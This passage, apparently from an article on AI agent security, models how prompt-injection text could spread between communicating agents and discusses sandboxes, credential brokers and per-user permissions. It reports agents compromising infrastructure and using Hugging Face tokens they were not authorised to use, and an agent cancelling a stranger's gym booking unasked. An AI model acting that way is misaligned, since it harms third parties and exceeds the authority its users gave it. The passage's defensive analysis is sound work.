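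As an illustration, suppose each affected agent sends the text to k other agents, and each recipient follows it and passes it on with probability p. The number of new cases per affected agent is:

R = k × p

The text spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Anthropic reports that about 0.1 per cent of single injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on one benchmark. With that p and k = 200 recipients per agent, R is 0.2. If an attacker found wording that worked one time in twenty, R would be 10, and limiting each agent to 15 recipients would lower it to 0.75. Real agents have overlapping contacts and run different models, so these numbers only illustrate how much the spread depends on p. Nobody has measured p for ordinary assistants.

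The Hugging Face incident doesn't provide that measurement, because OpenAI was running the agents without its usual safeguards. In a later test, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added ChatGPT's standing instructions and harness. This suggests that commercial assistants behave much better than the agents in the incident, but their better behavior is still a tendency of the model, which the sandbox doesn't enforce.

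The case for better configuration and design seems right for most evaluations and coding jobs, which need little contact with strangers. Green's doubts apply mainly to assistants whose job is to communicate, because harmful text travels through the same channel they need for their work.

### Reaching a service and being authorised to act there

In August an Australian user's AI agent, which ran on a Claude model, was booking a gym class. It found that the gym's booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it cancelled a stranger's without being asked. CoSAI points out that the agent never left its sandbox, if it had one, because it used a service it was allowed to use.

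A network rule decides whether an agent can reach the gym's system. It doesn't decide whose reservations the agent may change once it is there. For user u and reservation r, the two conditions are:

reach: the gym's system is on the approved list
authority to cancel: owner(r) = u

The agent met the first condition but not the second. The gym's software should have enforced the second, so this was a defect in the software. But an agent may try far more unusual requests than a person who only wants to book a class, so it is more likely to come across such defects.

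CoSAI recommends tying every permission to a particular user, action and resource, along with any conditions. If one agent hands work to another, the second should get no more authority than the first. Anthropic's fix for Cowork similarly checks whose account a request is for as well as where the request is going.

An agent can hold a valid credential without being authorised to use it. The Hugging Face tokens that OpenAI's agents found were genuine, so the service accepted them, but their owners had never authorised the agents to use them. A sandbox can prevent this by letting out only requests that use credentials supplied by its own broker.

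If the outside service doesn't check authority, the broker can. For the gym, the broker could look up the user's reservations and block requests to cancel any others. To do that, it has to identify cancellation requests and find the reservation number in each. An owner can write such rules for the few services an agent uses every week, but an agent that uses a new website for every task will often reach services that nobody has written rules for.
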